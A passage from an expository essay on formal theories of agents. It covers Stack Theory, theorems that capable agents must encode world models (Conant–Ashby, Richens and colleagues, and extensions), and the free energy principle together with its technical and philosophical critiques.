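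His alternative, Stack Theory, describes a system as a stack of layers, each of which runs on the one below, as software runs on a chip or an organ runs on its cells. Each layer has a vocabulary, a finite set of basic facts it can express. A statement is a set of these facts that can all be true together. A policy is also a statement, and its extension, Ext(π), contains every statement that includes it. A policy with a larger extension is weaker, because it leaves more options open.

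Suppose a bottom layer can express three facts, "switch 1 is on", "switch 2 is on" and "switch 3 is on". The policy "switch 1 is on" has four statements in its extension, since each of the other facts can be added or left out. The policy "switches 1 and 2 are on" has two. The statements in a policy's extension become the vocabulary of the next layer up, so that layer can form up to 2⁴ = 16 statements under the first policy and up to 2² = 4 under the second.

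Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, proves the general rule and names it the Law of the Stack:

ε + |*O*| ≤ 2^|Ext(π)|

Here π is the policy of the lower layer, *O* is the set of correct outputs for the task one layer up, and ε is the utility of that task, which Bennett uses to measure how adaptable the upper layer can be. A rigid lower layer therefore limits what the layer above it can do. Bennett argues that living things adapt efficiently because their cells and organs adapt too, whereas today's AI runs on chips whose design stays fixed.

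The theorem is sound, but it supports the comparison with biology less than it seems to. It sets only an upper limit, so a weak lower layer is necessary for adaptability but not sufficient. The limit also doubles with every statement in the lower layer's extension. With only 300 statements, that layer allows about 10⁹⁰ in the layer above, so a fixed chip may never come near its limit. Bennett's experiments instead tested how to choose between policies that fit the same data. In them, the weakest policy generalised at 110 to 500% of the rate of the simplest.

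Weakness depends on a layer's vocabulary much as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine. Bennett accepts this because the vocabulary is supposed to represent a particular body. That makes the choice less arbitrary if people can agree on which facts a chip or cell can express. If they can, Stack Theory could distinguish the delivery network from the lookup table, which have the same policy but place different constraints on the memory beneath them.

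## Proofs that capable agents must contain a world model

AIXI can predict its surroundings because Hutter built a list of possible environments into it. Other researchers have tried to prove that any agent needs a world model to perform well, however its designers built it. With such a proof, a theory could derive the world model from the agent's performance instead of assuming it.

### The good regulator theorem

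Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied regulators, which keep outcomes steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does. In their set-up, an event *s* happens in the outside system, the regulator gives a response *r*, and the two together determine an outcome *z*. The regulator may choose its response at random, with probabilities that depend on the event. It is optimal if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy:

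H(*Z*) = −Σ p(*z*) log p(*z*)

Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied.

The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same event. If a regulator sometimes gave two responses to one event, and they led to different outcomes, shifting some probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would lower the entropy, so the regulator would not be optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to an event must therefore lead to the same outcome. It can drop all but one of them, which leaves a mapping *h* from events to responses.

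Suppose the weather is either cold or mild, and a room reaches its target of 20 degrees only if the heater is on in cold weather and off in mild weather. The best thermostat switches the heater accordingly. Conant and Ashby call this thermostat a model of the weather because it maps each state of the weather to an action. They concluded that a designer of regulators has to make models, and that a brain has to model its environment to the extent that it regulates successfully and efficiently.

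This is a very weak kind of model. In a cellar that stays at 12 degrees whatever the weather, a thermostat that never switches on is optimal. The mapping "cold → off, mild → off" then counts as a model, even though it contains no information about the weather. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, quoted in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, calls the 1970 paper's title and summary "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". A comment on Wentworth's essay *Fixing the good regulator theorem* says that low entropy has little to do with good outcomes. A thermostat that held the room at a constant 50 degrees would be as optimal as one that held it at 20. Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, although these regulators are needlessly complicated.

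In Wentworth's repair, the regulator must summarise its observations before it learns which of many tasks it will face. To do as well as possible on all of them with the smallest possible summary, it must keep exactly what the observations reveal about the system. Preparing for many tasks requires information useful for all of them, whereas a fixed habit is often enough for one. Wentworth later proposed a programme of "selection theorems" about what capable agents must be like, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) pursues it for decisions under uncertainty.

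### Doorstops and detectives

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that every good regulator has a model, using a different definition of "model". The agent has an internal state *x*, which determines its action and changes with each sensor reading. The environment has a state *y*, which the agent may observe only partly. An observer chooses which pairs (*x*, *y*) are acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set *R* of acceptable pairs that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it.

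The observer can then treat the agent in state *x* as believing that the environment is in one of the states

B(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) is in *R*}.

For example, if *R* pairs "heater on" only with room temperatures from 19 to 22 degrees, the observer can read "heater on" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 22 degrees. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently. The belief B(*x*), the agent's action and the next sensor reading together determine which states the environment might now be in. The agent's new belief always includes all of these states, though it may also include others.

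The theorem needs few assumptions, but it applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" is always that the world is in *R*. Having a model in this sense therefore cannot distinguish minds from doorstops. Virgo and colleagues call the doorstop's model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, but they don't yet have a precise measure of how far a system is from the trivial case. They also emphasise that the model depends partly on the observer, who decides where the agent ends, what its goal is and which set *R* to use.

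### The theorem of Richens and colleagues

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition. A world model has to estimate the transition probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The paper doesn't accept a fixed mapping from events to responses as evidence of a model.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and don't change over time. Every state can be reached from every other, which rules out irreversible accidents such as breaking the parcel. The agent observes the whole state and doesn't act at random.

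Unlike AIXI, this agent receives a goal as an input. The simplest goal is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, such as "reach the parcel, then reach the door", and the word "or" can join alternative sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success must satisfy

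P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds),

where δ is the permitted failure rate. If the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

Under these assumptions, the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof doesn't depend on how the agent works or how it learned, so it covers both neural networks and symbolic systems. Unlike the theorems about expected utility, it also doesn't require the agent to have consistent preferences.

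The theorem does not apply to the three delivery controllers because each has only one goal. To use it, the engineers would have to extend the controllers to accept many goals as inputs.

### Reading a probability from bets

Suppose they do, and that one square of the floor is icy. There, the action "north" moves the robot north with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it where it is. The engineers want to learn this number from the robot's choices. They give it a goal with two alternatives, both of which require it to try "north" on the icy square 10 times:

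- go north now, and then succeed at most *k* times in the 10 trials, or
- go east now, and then succeed more than *k* times.

The robot's first action shows which alternative it has chosen. There is no deadline and every state is reachable, so the robot can always get back to the ice for the next trial. The number of successes therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated flips of a biased coin.

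| *k* | Chance of at most *k* | Chance of more than *k* | Optimal first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | East |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | East |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | North |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | North |

An optimal robot switches from east to north at *k* = 7. Richens and colleagues' algorithm starts at *k* = 1 and raises *k* until the agent switches. It then subtracts a half from *k* and divides by the number of trials, which gives (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65. Their general error bound uses the simpler estimate 7/10 = 0.7. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole world model.

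In the paper's notation, each alternative is a long list of sequences joined by "or". At *k* = 7, 968 sequences of successes and failures satisfy the first alternative and 56 satisfy the second. Each sequence has 21 sub-goals: the first action, then 10 rounds of reaching the ice and getting the result the sequence specifies.

An imperfect robot may bet on the less likely alternative if the two chances are close enough. It still has to switch at 7 if its failure rate is below about 0.38, but with a failure rate of 0.5 it could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

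### Longer goals and better agents

The table gives the theorem's maximum error for the icy square.

| Trials | Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

More trials help because the fraction of successes clusters more tightly around the true probability. A robot that estimated that "north" worked 65% of the time would make the same bets over 10 trials as one that knew the true figure was 70%. But over 100 trials, the first would switch at 65 and the second at 70, so the error would start to affect the first robot's performance. Lowering the failure rate helps because it allows fewer bad bets. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode the probability accurately if it does so on long enough goals.

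Rare events are an exception. If "north" worked only 1% of the time, an optimal robot would make the same bets over 10 trials as it would if "north" never worked. Agents with limited competence can therefore ignore unlikely transitions.

Agents that pursue only immediate goals need no world model in this sense. To reach the next square in one step, the robot has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. "North" is a better choice than "east" whether they work 70% and 20% of the time or 7% and 2%. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such goals is not enough to bound any individual transition probability.

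The variety of goals also matters. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that an optimal policy for a single reward function contains *n* log *m* bits of information about its environment, where *n* is now the number of states and *m* the number of actions. The result assumes an observer who initially considers every set of transition probabilities equally likely. On one fixed floor, the delivery robot has 25 × 26 = 650 states and 6 actions, so its policy contains about 1,680 bits, or 210 bytes. That is enough to record the best action in each state, but far too little to record every transition probability precisely. The researchers' informal account, *How much information does an optimal policy contain*, notes that many goals don't require full information about the world.

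### The experiments

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each action had at most five possible results in any state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training.

They used a simpler algorithm that has weaker guarantees and compares a run of successes with a run of failures. On the icy square, 10 successes in a row have a probability of 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028. Two failures in a row are more likely (0.09), but three are slightly less likely (0.027), so an optimal robot changes its bet at three. The algorithm then solves P¹⁰ = (1 − P)^2.5, which gives P ≈ 0.72.

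| Steps of training | Mean error at goal depth 10 | Mean error at goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.031 |

Longer goals improved the recovered world model much more for well-trained agents than for poorly trained ones, whose behaviour contained less accurate information. Every agent failed completely on at least some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell at roughly the predicted rate as the agents became able to handle longer goals. This suggests that the method can work even when an agent is competent at some goals and not others.

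The experiments tested whether the algorithm could recover an agent's world model from the agent's choices alone. They are weaker evidence about whether agents without a built-in model acquire one, because each agent had an explicit world model and planned with it. A network without a built-in model would be a stronger test of the theorem's claim.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise their choices. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that chose each bet by tossing a fair coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the environment. The paper also proves that, for agents that do not randomise, goals with two alternative sequences are enough.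 These sequences resemble the runs of successes and failures in the experiments, and as they get longer the error shrinks faster, in proportion to log *n*/*n* instead of 1/√*n*.

The same paper extends the theorem to partly observed environments. Even if every square looks identical, an optimal agent's bets reveal the true transition probabilities, because the goals refer to the real states and have no deadline. The agent needs knowledge only to place its bet. It can then wander at random until it has made all the trials, and it may succeed without ever knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for slowness, and that an agent whose goals concern only its observations may not need to know the underlying world.

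Goyal and Yadav's 2026 extension, *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, instead recovers a model that predicts the agent's observations. It shows that an agent must encode such a model if it is optimal for a rich enough set of goals in a partly observed environment (a POMDP) that can be reset. In a POMDP, what an agent should expect next depends on its whole history, so trials that start from different histories may test different probabilities. After a reset, the agent can try to recreate a history and repeat the same test.

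Recreating a history exactly takes about 1,000 attempts on average if it contains ten chance events that each had a probability of one half. Goyal and Yadav therefore also accept histories that leave the agent with nearly the same beliefs about the hidden state. This adds a small, bounded error and reduces the number of attempts exponentially. Their result suits real agents better than one about states that nobody can observe, but it requires optimal performance and an environment that restarts, and many real environments don't restart.

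Even a perfect list of transition probabilities may not show what causes what. Suppose a warning light and a door lock always change together. A robot can plan around them without knowing which controls the other, but if someone disconnects the light, it needs to know. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that agents that still perform well after a wide range of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model. Adapting to new environments therefore takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

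### Recoverable from behaviour, or represented inside

The main objection is that the theorem concerns only the policy. If engineers recorded the extended network's action for every goal and history in a table, the algorithm would recover the same transition probabilities from the table, even though the table only stores actions. The theorem would then show nothing about how an agent represents the world.

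Richens and colleagues accept much of this. They say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. But the plain-language summary of the work, *General agents need world models*, concludes that there is "no capability without understanding". The proof also applies to a lookup table, so it supports that conclusion only if a lookup table can understand things.

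Their best reply is that a network's internal activity determines its policy, so the information must be somewhere in that activity. This is true, but it doesn't show what form the information takes. Each query produces a single bet, and the probability can be inferred only from the point at which the bets change. The number 0.7 need not exist anywhere in the network at any one time, just as it is spread over separate rows in the table.

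The theorem does help with a related worry, that someone interpreting an agent might be supplying the information instead of finding it. A trained probe can introduce this problem because researchers fit it to the network they are studying. The extraction algorithm is the same for every agent and contains no information about the particular floor. But it relies on the agent being competent. If a robot switches at *k* = 4, the true probability may be about 0.4, or the robot may be mistaken about the ice. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent is instead assumed to act well by the standards of its own world model, the same algorithm recovers that model, even if the model is wrong.

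A world model is recoverable from behaviour if some procedure can calculate it from the policy. It is represented inside the system if part of the system carries the predictions and the system uses that part to choose its actions. The planner has a model in both senses. If an engineer changed its stored probability for the ice from 0.7 to 0.2, the planner would switch bets at *k* = 2 and might plan routes around the icy square. Changing one row of the table would alter only one answer. Researchers can't tell from behaviour whether the network is more like the planner or the table, so they have to change its internal activity and observe what happens.

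Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of test can be circular, because assuming that an agent will adapt sensibly to such changes comes close to assuming that it has a causal world model. But researchers can check whether the agent adapts instead of assuming it. Examining the agent's internals can also reveal knowledge that the extraction algorithm misses, for example in an agent that predicts well but plans badly.

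Another reply, in *What environment properties select agents for world modeling*, is that although an infinite lookup table could imitate an agent, real systems have too little memory. By Cifuentes's count, a robot with 650 states and 6 actions faces on the order of 10⁴⁹⁰⁰⁰ goals of depth 21 with two alternatives. No physical table could list an answer to each, but a planner can work the answers out from a few numbers for each of the robot's 3,900 combinations of state and action.

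This is a good reason to expect real general agents to compute their answers from something compact. But it relies on a limit on memory and a much wider range of goals than the theorem needs. In this example, the proof uses only about ten bets per transition, which a table could easily store. A compact system also doesn't have to store transition probabilities. It might store rules of thumb that together produce the right actions, although the rules would have to agree with the probabilities wherever a mistake would hurt its performance too much.

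### World models as a requirement

Several theories assume that agents have world models, including active inference, which assumes that every agent has a generative model. Richens and colleagues suggest assuming competence instead, because competence can be measured. A theory then doesn't need to require a recoverable world model for agents within the theorem's scope, because the theorem shows that they have one. Requiring the model to be internal still needs separate support.

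Outside that scope, requiring a world model raises the same problem as requiring composition, because an animal with a few fixed goals might cope without knowing any transition probabilities. A theory limited to general-purpose agents avoids this problem and can derive the world model from the range and length of the goals they can achieve.

The theorem also bears on the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without internal representations of it. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. The term usually describes training methods that don't give the agent an explicit predictor. Such methods may still produce general agents, but the theorem implies that the resulting policies would encode a model of the environment. Brooks could accept this and still deny that the agent consults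 an internal model when it acts.

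## The free energy principle

Richens and colleagues derive a world model from an agent's competence at many goals. The neuroscientist Karl Friston assumes much less, only that a thing persists. His free energy principle holds that anything that stays distinct from its surroundings will look as if it is inferring what those surroundings are like. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) start from the assumption that a thing exists and work out what it must do as a result, whereas biologists often ask what a thing must do in order to exist.

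### Persistence and surprisal

The derivation begins with an equation for how the state *x* of a whole system, meaning a thing together with its surroundings, changes over time:

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + noise

The flow *f*(*x*) is the rate and direction in which the state would change without the noise. Friston assumes that the system settles into a steady state, in which the probability *p*(*x*) of finding it in each state no longer changes. The surprisal of a state is −ln *p*(*x*), so rare states have high surprisal.

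Suppose an animal's temperature drifts back towards 37 degrees at the rate *f*(*x*) = −(*x* − 37), while noise of strength Γ disturbs it. In the long run, its temperature follows a bell curve centred on 37 with variance Γ. The surprisal is then (*x* − 37)²/2Γ plus a constant, and its slope is (*x* − 37)/Γ. Multiplying the slope by −Γ gives −(*x* − 37), which is the flow *f*(*x*). Saying that the temperature moves towards less surprising values is therefore the same as saying that it returns to 37, because the probabilities were derived from the flow. Friston and colleagues call the principle "(almost) tautological".

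When a system has several variables, its flow can also have a solenoidal part, which circulates among equally probable states instead of moving toward more probable ones. A marble rolling around the inside of a bowl at a constant height moves this way. Friston and colleagues associate solenoidal flow with the rhythms of living things, such as breathing and walking.

### Markov blankets

The next step divides the system's states into four groups.

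| States | What directly influences them | Example in a single-celled organism |
|---|---|---|
| External | External, sensory and active states | The surrounding fluid |
| Sensory | External, sensory and active states | The surface of the cell membrane |
| Active | Sensory, active and internal states | Protein filaments under the membrane |
| Internal | Sensory, active and internal states | The rest of the cell |

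The inside and the outside affect each other only through the sensory and active states. These two groups form a Markov blanket if, once their values are known, the internal states *i* and external states *e* are statistically independent:

*p*(*e*, *i* | *s*, *a*) = *p*(*e* | *s*, *a*) *p*(*i* | *s*, *a*)

Someone who knew the exact state of the cell's membrane and filaments would then learn nothing more about the surrounding fluid by looking inside the cell.

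For each state of the blanket, there is a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states. Friston treats the most likely internal state as encoding that distribution. As the blanket changes, the internal states tend towards their new most likely values, and so towards encoding the belief that Bayes' rule would give. In this sense, the internal states "infer" the external states.

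The pairing is a stipulation. Friston and colleagues point out that one could swap the labels and describe the external states as tracking the internal ones. By that reasoning, a room infers the state of its thermostat just as the thermostat infers the state of the room.

Bayesian inference also needs a generative model, which gives the joint probability of causes and observations. In this derivation, the generative model is the steady-state distribution. Every persisting thing with a Markov blanket therefore has a world model, but only in a very weak sense. The model consists of statistical facts about the thing and its surroundings together, and no part of the thing has to store it.

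### Variational free energy

Variational free energy measures how well a belief fits an observation. If *q*(*h*) is the probability that the belief gives to a hidden cause *h*, and *o* is the observation, the free energy is

*F* = Σ *q*(*h*) ln [*q*(*h*) / *p*(*h*, *o*)] = D[*q*(*h*) ‖ *p*(*h* | *o*)] − ln *p*(*o*).

The term D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the belief matches the posterior given by Bayes' rule and positive otherwise. The other term is the surprisal of the observation. Free energy is therefore never lower than the surprisal, and equals it only when the belief matches the posterior.

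Suppose rain has a prior probability of 0.3, and the grass is wet with probability 0.9 if it rained and 0.2 if it didn't. The joint probability of rain and wet grass is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and that of no rain and wet grass is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Wet grass therefore has a total probability of 0.41. Someone who sees wet grass and thinks that rain is as likely as not has a free energy of

0.5 ln(0.5/0.27) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.14) ≈ 0.945.

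Bayes' rule gives rain a probability of 0.27/0.41 ≈ 0.66. The free energy of that belief is −ln 0.41 ≈ 0.892, which is the minimum.

| Belief that it rained | Complexity | Inaccuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (unchanged from the prior) | 0 | 1.158 | 1.158 |
| 0.50 | 0.087 | 0.857 | 0.945 |
| 0.66 (correct) | 0.273 | 0.619 | 0.892 |
| 1.00 (certain) | 1.204 | 0.105 | 1.309 |

Free energy also equals complexity (how far the belief has moved from the prior) plus inaccuracy (how badly the belief predicts the observation). One row is off by 0.001 because of rounding. Certainty that it rained predicts the wet grass best, but it is too far from the prior to minimize free energy.

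Bayes' rule is easy to apply here because the sum covers only two possible causes. With 100 yes-or-no causes, it would cover about 10³⁰ combinations. Statisticians and engineers avoid that sum by choosing a simple form for the belief and adjusting it until the free energy stops falling. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) notes that machine-learning researchers use the same quantity with the opposite sign and call it the "evidence lower bound".

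### Active inference

An observer can also reduce free energy by changing the observation. In the example, dry grass has a probability of 0.59 and a surprisal of about 0.528. Drying the lawn would lower the minimum free energy from 0.892 to 0.528. The model has no separate term for what the observer wants. To describe a gardener who wants wet grass, a modeller gives wet grass a high prior probability, and the gardener then acts to make the prediction come true.

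Active inference is the theory that perception and action both minimise free energy, perception by changing beliefs and action by changing what the senses receive. It treats a goal as a prediction that the agent acts to make true instead of revising, an idea that Richard Ngo uses in a theory of agents made of sub-agents. Researchers model planning with expected free energy, which scores possible courses of action by their likely results and favours those that lead to preferred outcomes or provide information.

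Friston and colleagues illustrate active inference with a simulated arm. The model predicts that a series of invisible points will attract the arm's finger, one after another. The points do not exist, and the arm obeys Newton's laws. But the simulated muscles act to reduce the difference between predicted and sensed movement, so the finger traces something like handwriting. One internal variable responds to downward strokes both when the arm writes and when the model only observes the same movements, much as mirror neurons do.

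### From cells to societies

The principle's claimed scope is very broad. *Five Fristonian Formulae* (2025) applies it to organelles, cells, organs, organisms, societies and anything else definable as a bounded, self-organising entity. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* applies active inference to power in society, and *Design, Cups, and Blankets* applies the principle to product design. Bennett connects the principle to Stack Theory. If every future in which a system survives is equally likely, minimising free energy amounts to keeping as many of those futures open as possible, which is what a weak policy does.

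Friston and colleagues accept that most of their derivation applies to candle flames as well as people. To separate the two, they define precise particles, whose own states have almost no random noise. They suggest that living things are precise because they are large. For example, averaging the activity of thousands of neurons cancels out the noise in individual ones. But precision can't be what makes something a mind, because planets also move with very little noise.

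A footnote in the same paper adds a stricter condition. The straightforward version of the principle applies only if a thing has more internal states than sensory states and more active states than sensory states. A "state" here means a variable, such as one voltage. Friston and colleagues conclude that the principle is about large things with nontrivial internal dynamics.

This condition would exclude all three delivery controllers. Each receives at least 28 variables, one for each of the 25 squares and others for the positions of the robot, the parcel and the door, but sends only one motor command at a time. An engineer could avoid this exclusion by counting every voltage in the motors as an active state. Whether the controllers are in scope therefore depends on how finely someone describes them, which was also the difficulty with Putnam's machine tables.

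If the controllers do qualify, the principle describes them all in the same way. They receive a full description of the floor, so the correct belief is certainty about the actual floor. The planner's working memory, the network's activity and the table's current row would all encode this belief. The principle doesn't require any of the controllers to combine concepts, and it doesn't distinguish searching for an answer from looking one up.

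### A principle and the models built on it

Friston and colleagues compare the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, which a physicist can use to calculate a ball's path only when given the ball's mass and the forces on it. They write that the free energy principle "is not a falsifiable theory about the way 'things' behave" but a description of things that they have defined in a particular way. A researcher who uses it to model a particular animal has to choose a generative model, and that choice is a falsifiable theory. They allow that the principle itself may be falsifiable in so far as its assumptions are about a specific class of real things.

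The philosopher Mel Andrews (2021) defends this division in *The Math Is Not the Territory*. Andrews distinguishes a model's structure, which is its mathematics, from its construal, which is what a scientist takes the mathematics to represent. On this account, the free energy principle is only a structure. Scientists can test the models they build with it, but demanding that the principle itself be falsifiable is a category error, like demanding an experiment to refute calculus.

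Critics reply that this protects the principle too well, because if a model fails, its author can replace the generative model and keep the principle. Friston and Allan Hobson have used free energy to explain dreaming, which might look like a counterexample because the brain stays active during sleep with little input from the senses. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports a related complaint, that the predictions of active inference differ too little from those of other theories to be falsifiable.

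Andrews's defence is sound for a language in Carnap's sense, and Lakatos would have allowed a research programme to protect its core. But if a model's failure doesn't count against the principle, its success can't count as evidence for it. Supporters sometimes forget this. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, write that "anything that exists is actively seeking evidence for its existence", which sounds like a discovery about the world. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, note that theories about neurons, bacteria and plants draw much of their intellectual support from the principle, though they don't depend on it entirely.

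### A test on cultured neurons

Takuya Isomura, Friston and colleagues (2023) tested one such model in *Experimental Validation of the Free-Energy Principle with In Vitro Neural Networks*. They grew networks of rat cortical neurons in dishes fitted with electrodes. Two hidden signals switched on and off independently, and a computer mixed them into pulses on 32 electrodes, half of which mostly followed the first signal and half the second. Recovering the signals from this mixture is a small inference problem, like telling apart two voices speaking at once.

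Over many sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to the first signal and others mainly to the second. The researchers had fitted a generative model to the neurons' early responses and used it to predict how their connections would change. The later sessions matched these predictions, and the changes reduced the free energy calculated from the model. Drugs that made the neurons more or less excitable disrupted the separation of the signals. In the model, this disruption results from a change in the network's prior beliefs.

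The predictions could have failed, so their success is evidence for the model. It is weaker evidence that neurons are best described in terms of free energy, because the model's rule for changing connections is a form of Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. Neuroscientists proposed that rule long before Friston's work. The experiment also tested only the inference half of active inference, because the neurons could not influence the pulses they received.

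### Errors in the derivation

Even if nobody can refute the principle by experiment, its derivation can contain mistakes. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) identifies several gaps in the version Friston published in 2013.

The first is that Friston and his co-authors had treated two definitions of a Markov blanket as equivalent. One concerns direct influence, as in the table of four groups above, and the other concerns statistical independence. Biehl and colleagues prove that neither implies the other. In one of their counterexamples, four variables influence one another with equal strength, except that the internal and external variables are shielded from each other as the first definition requires. The internal and external variables still have a correlation of about 0.15 given the current state of the blanket, because past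 events affected both through the blanket and its current state doesn't fully record those events.

The second gap concerns inference. In 2013, Friston claimed that the flow of the internal and active states always reduces the free energy of some belief that the internal states encode. Biehl and colleagues give examples of systems in which no such belief exists. They also show that where one exists, it can be arbitrarily far from the correct belief. The flow depends only on the slope of the free energy, so adding the same error to the free energy everywhere doesn't change it.

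Later versions avoid these counterexamples by attaching the belief to the most likely internal state for a given blanket, rather than the actual one. Biehl and colleagues regard this as a different proposal, which their proofs do not refute. But the most likely internal state depends only on the blanket, so it can't contain information that the blanket lacks. They therefore question whether the inside of the thing should be said to encode the belief, since the same could be said of the blanket.

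Friston, Da Costa and Parr reply that some of these observations "are correct and none confound the FEP". They restrict the principle to blankets that arise from a lack of direct influence and rule out certain solenoidal flows across the blanket. They also say that the interpretation as inference holds only on average. They argue that an error in the belief does no harm as long as it is about the same everywhere, but acknowledge that nothing guarantees this.

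### How many systems qualify

Aguilera and colleagues examined how many systems meet the restricted conditions. In the simplest suitable class, linear systems whose parts influence one another only weakly, most did not. In general, a system meets the conditions only if its groups of states interact symmetrically, so that the environment affects the sensors exactly as strongly as the sensors affect the environment. A thermometer outside a window doesn't meet this requirement, because the weather changes the thermometer but the thermometer does almost nothing to the weather. Aguilera and colleagues think living things don't usually meet it either.

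They also object to the claim that inference holds on average. The derivation uses the average flow of the external states for a given state of the blanket. But the average rate at which something changes can differ from the rate at which its average changes. Take one external variable *y* and one blanket variable *b*, with equal and independent noise of strength Γ = 1 on each:

d*y*/d*t* = −*y* + 3*b* + noise
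d*b*/d*t* = −*y* − *b* + noise

In the steady state, the best estimate of *y* given *b* is its most likely value, *b*/3. When *b* = 1, this is 1/3, and the average flow of *y* at that point is −1/3 + 3 = 8/3, which is away from zero. But *b* is falling at an average rate of 4/3, so the best estimate of *y* is moving towards zero at an average rate of 4/9.

Aguilera and colleagues found similar differences in simulations, even with very little noise. They compare the principle to the claim that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average. That claim may be true, but it doesn't help much to predict what a particular animal will do next, because that depends on the animal's history.

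Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, accept that a lack of direct influence does not guarantee a blanket. They work out exactly when it does lead to one in systems whose steady state is a bell curve. They argue that blankets may be common in large systems whose parts interact only with their neighbours. Each condition for a blanket requires a sum of products to be zero. In these systems most of the terms are zero, and the whole sum is more likely to be zero as the system gets larger. They leave open whether real systems are like this. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) tested two standard models and found that sparse connections did not guarantee a blanket in either.

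In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) considers the two main derivations he examines in Aguilera and colleagues' paper largely correct but not fatal to the principle, and conjectures that a version based on paths, which are whole histories of states, would restore its explanatory power. Friston and colleagues show that when the inside and the outside do not directly influence each other, their histories are independent given the starting state and the blanket's entire history. This solves the first problem that Biehl and colleagues raised, because the full history includes the past events that the blanket's present state leaves out. It does not show that the resulting description predicts much about a noisy system's behaviour. Friston and colleagues come closer to showing this for precise particles, which always follow their most likely path, but that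 claim covers only systems with almost no noise of their own.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly applied the principle without settling these disputes. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (October 2026) still described the criticisms of Markov blankets, solenoidal flows and the link between noise and inference as debated. It also points out that a surprisal can equal a minimised free energy even if no physical system is carrying out Bayesian inference.

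### Boundaries in models and boundaries in nature

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues (2022) raise a more philosophical objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for reasoning about statistical models. If tomorrow's weather depends on yesterday's only through today's, then today's weather is a Markov blanket between the two. Such a blanket is defined by statistical dependencies in a model and need not be a physical boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues call these Pearl blankets, and use the term Friston blankets for supposed physical boundaries between an agent and its environment. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets cannot establish that Friston blankets exist without further assumptions about which variables are real parts of the world and which are only convenient for a modeller.

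*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) replies that the two interpretations lie on a continuum. This is reasonable for a cell, whose membrane would appear in almost any good model of it, but less helpful for a society or a delivery robot. One engineer might count the robot's battery as internal and another as part of the environment, and each could find a blanket in their own model. Anyone who says the robot's mind ends at one of these blankets needs a reason to prefer that model.

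### Wide and narrow versions

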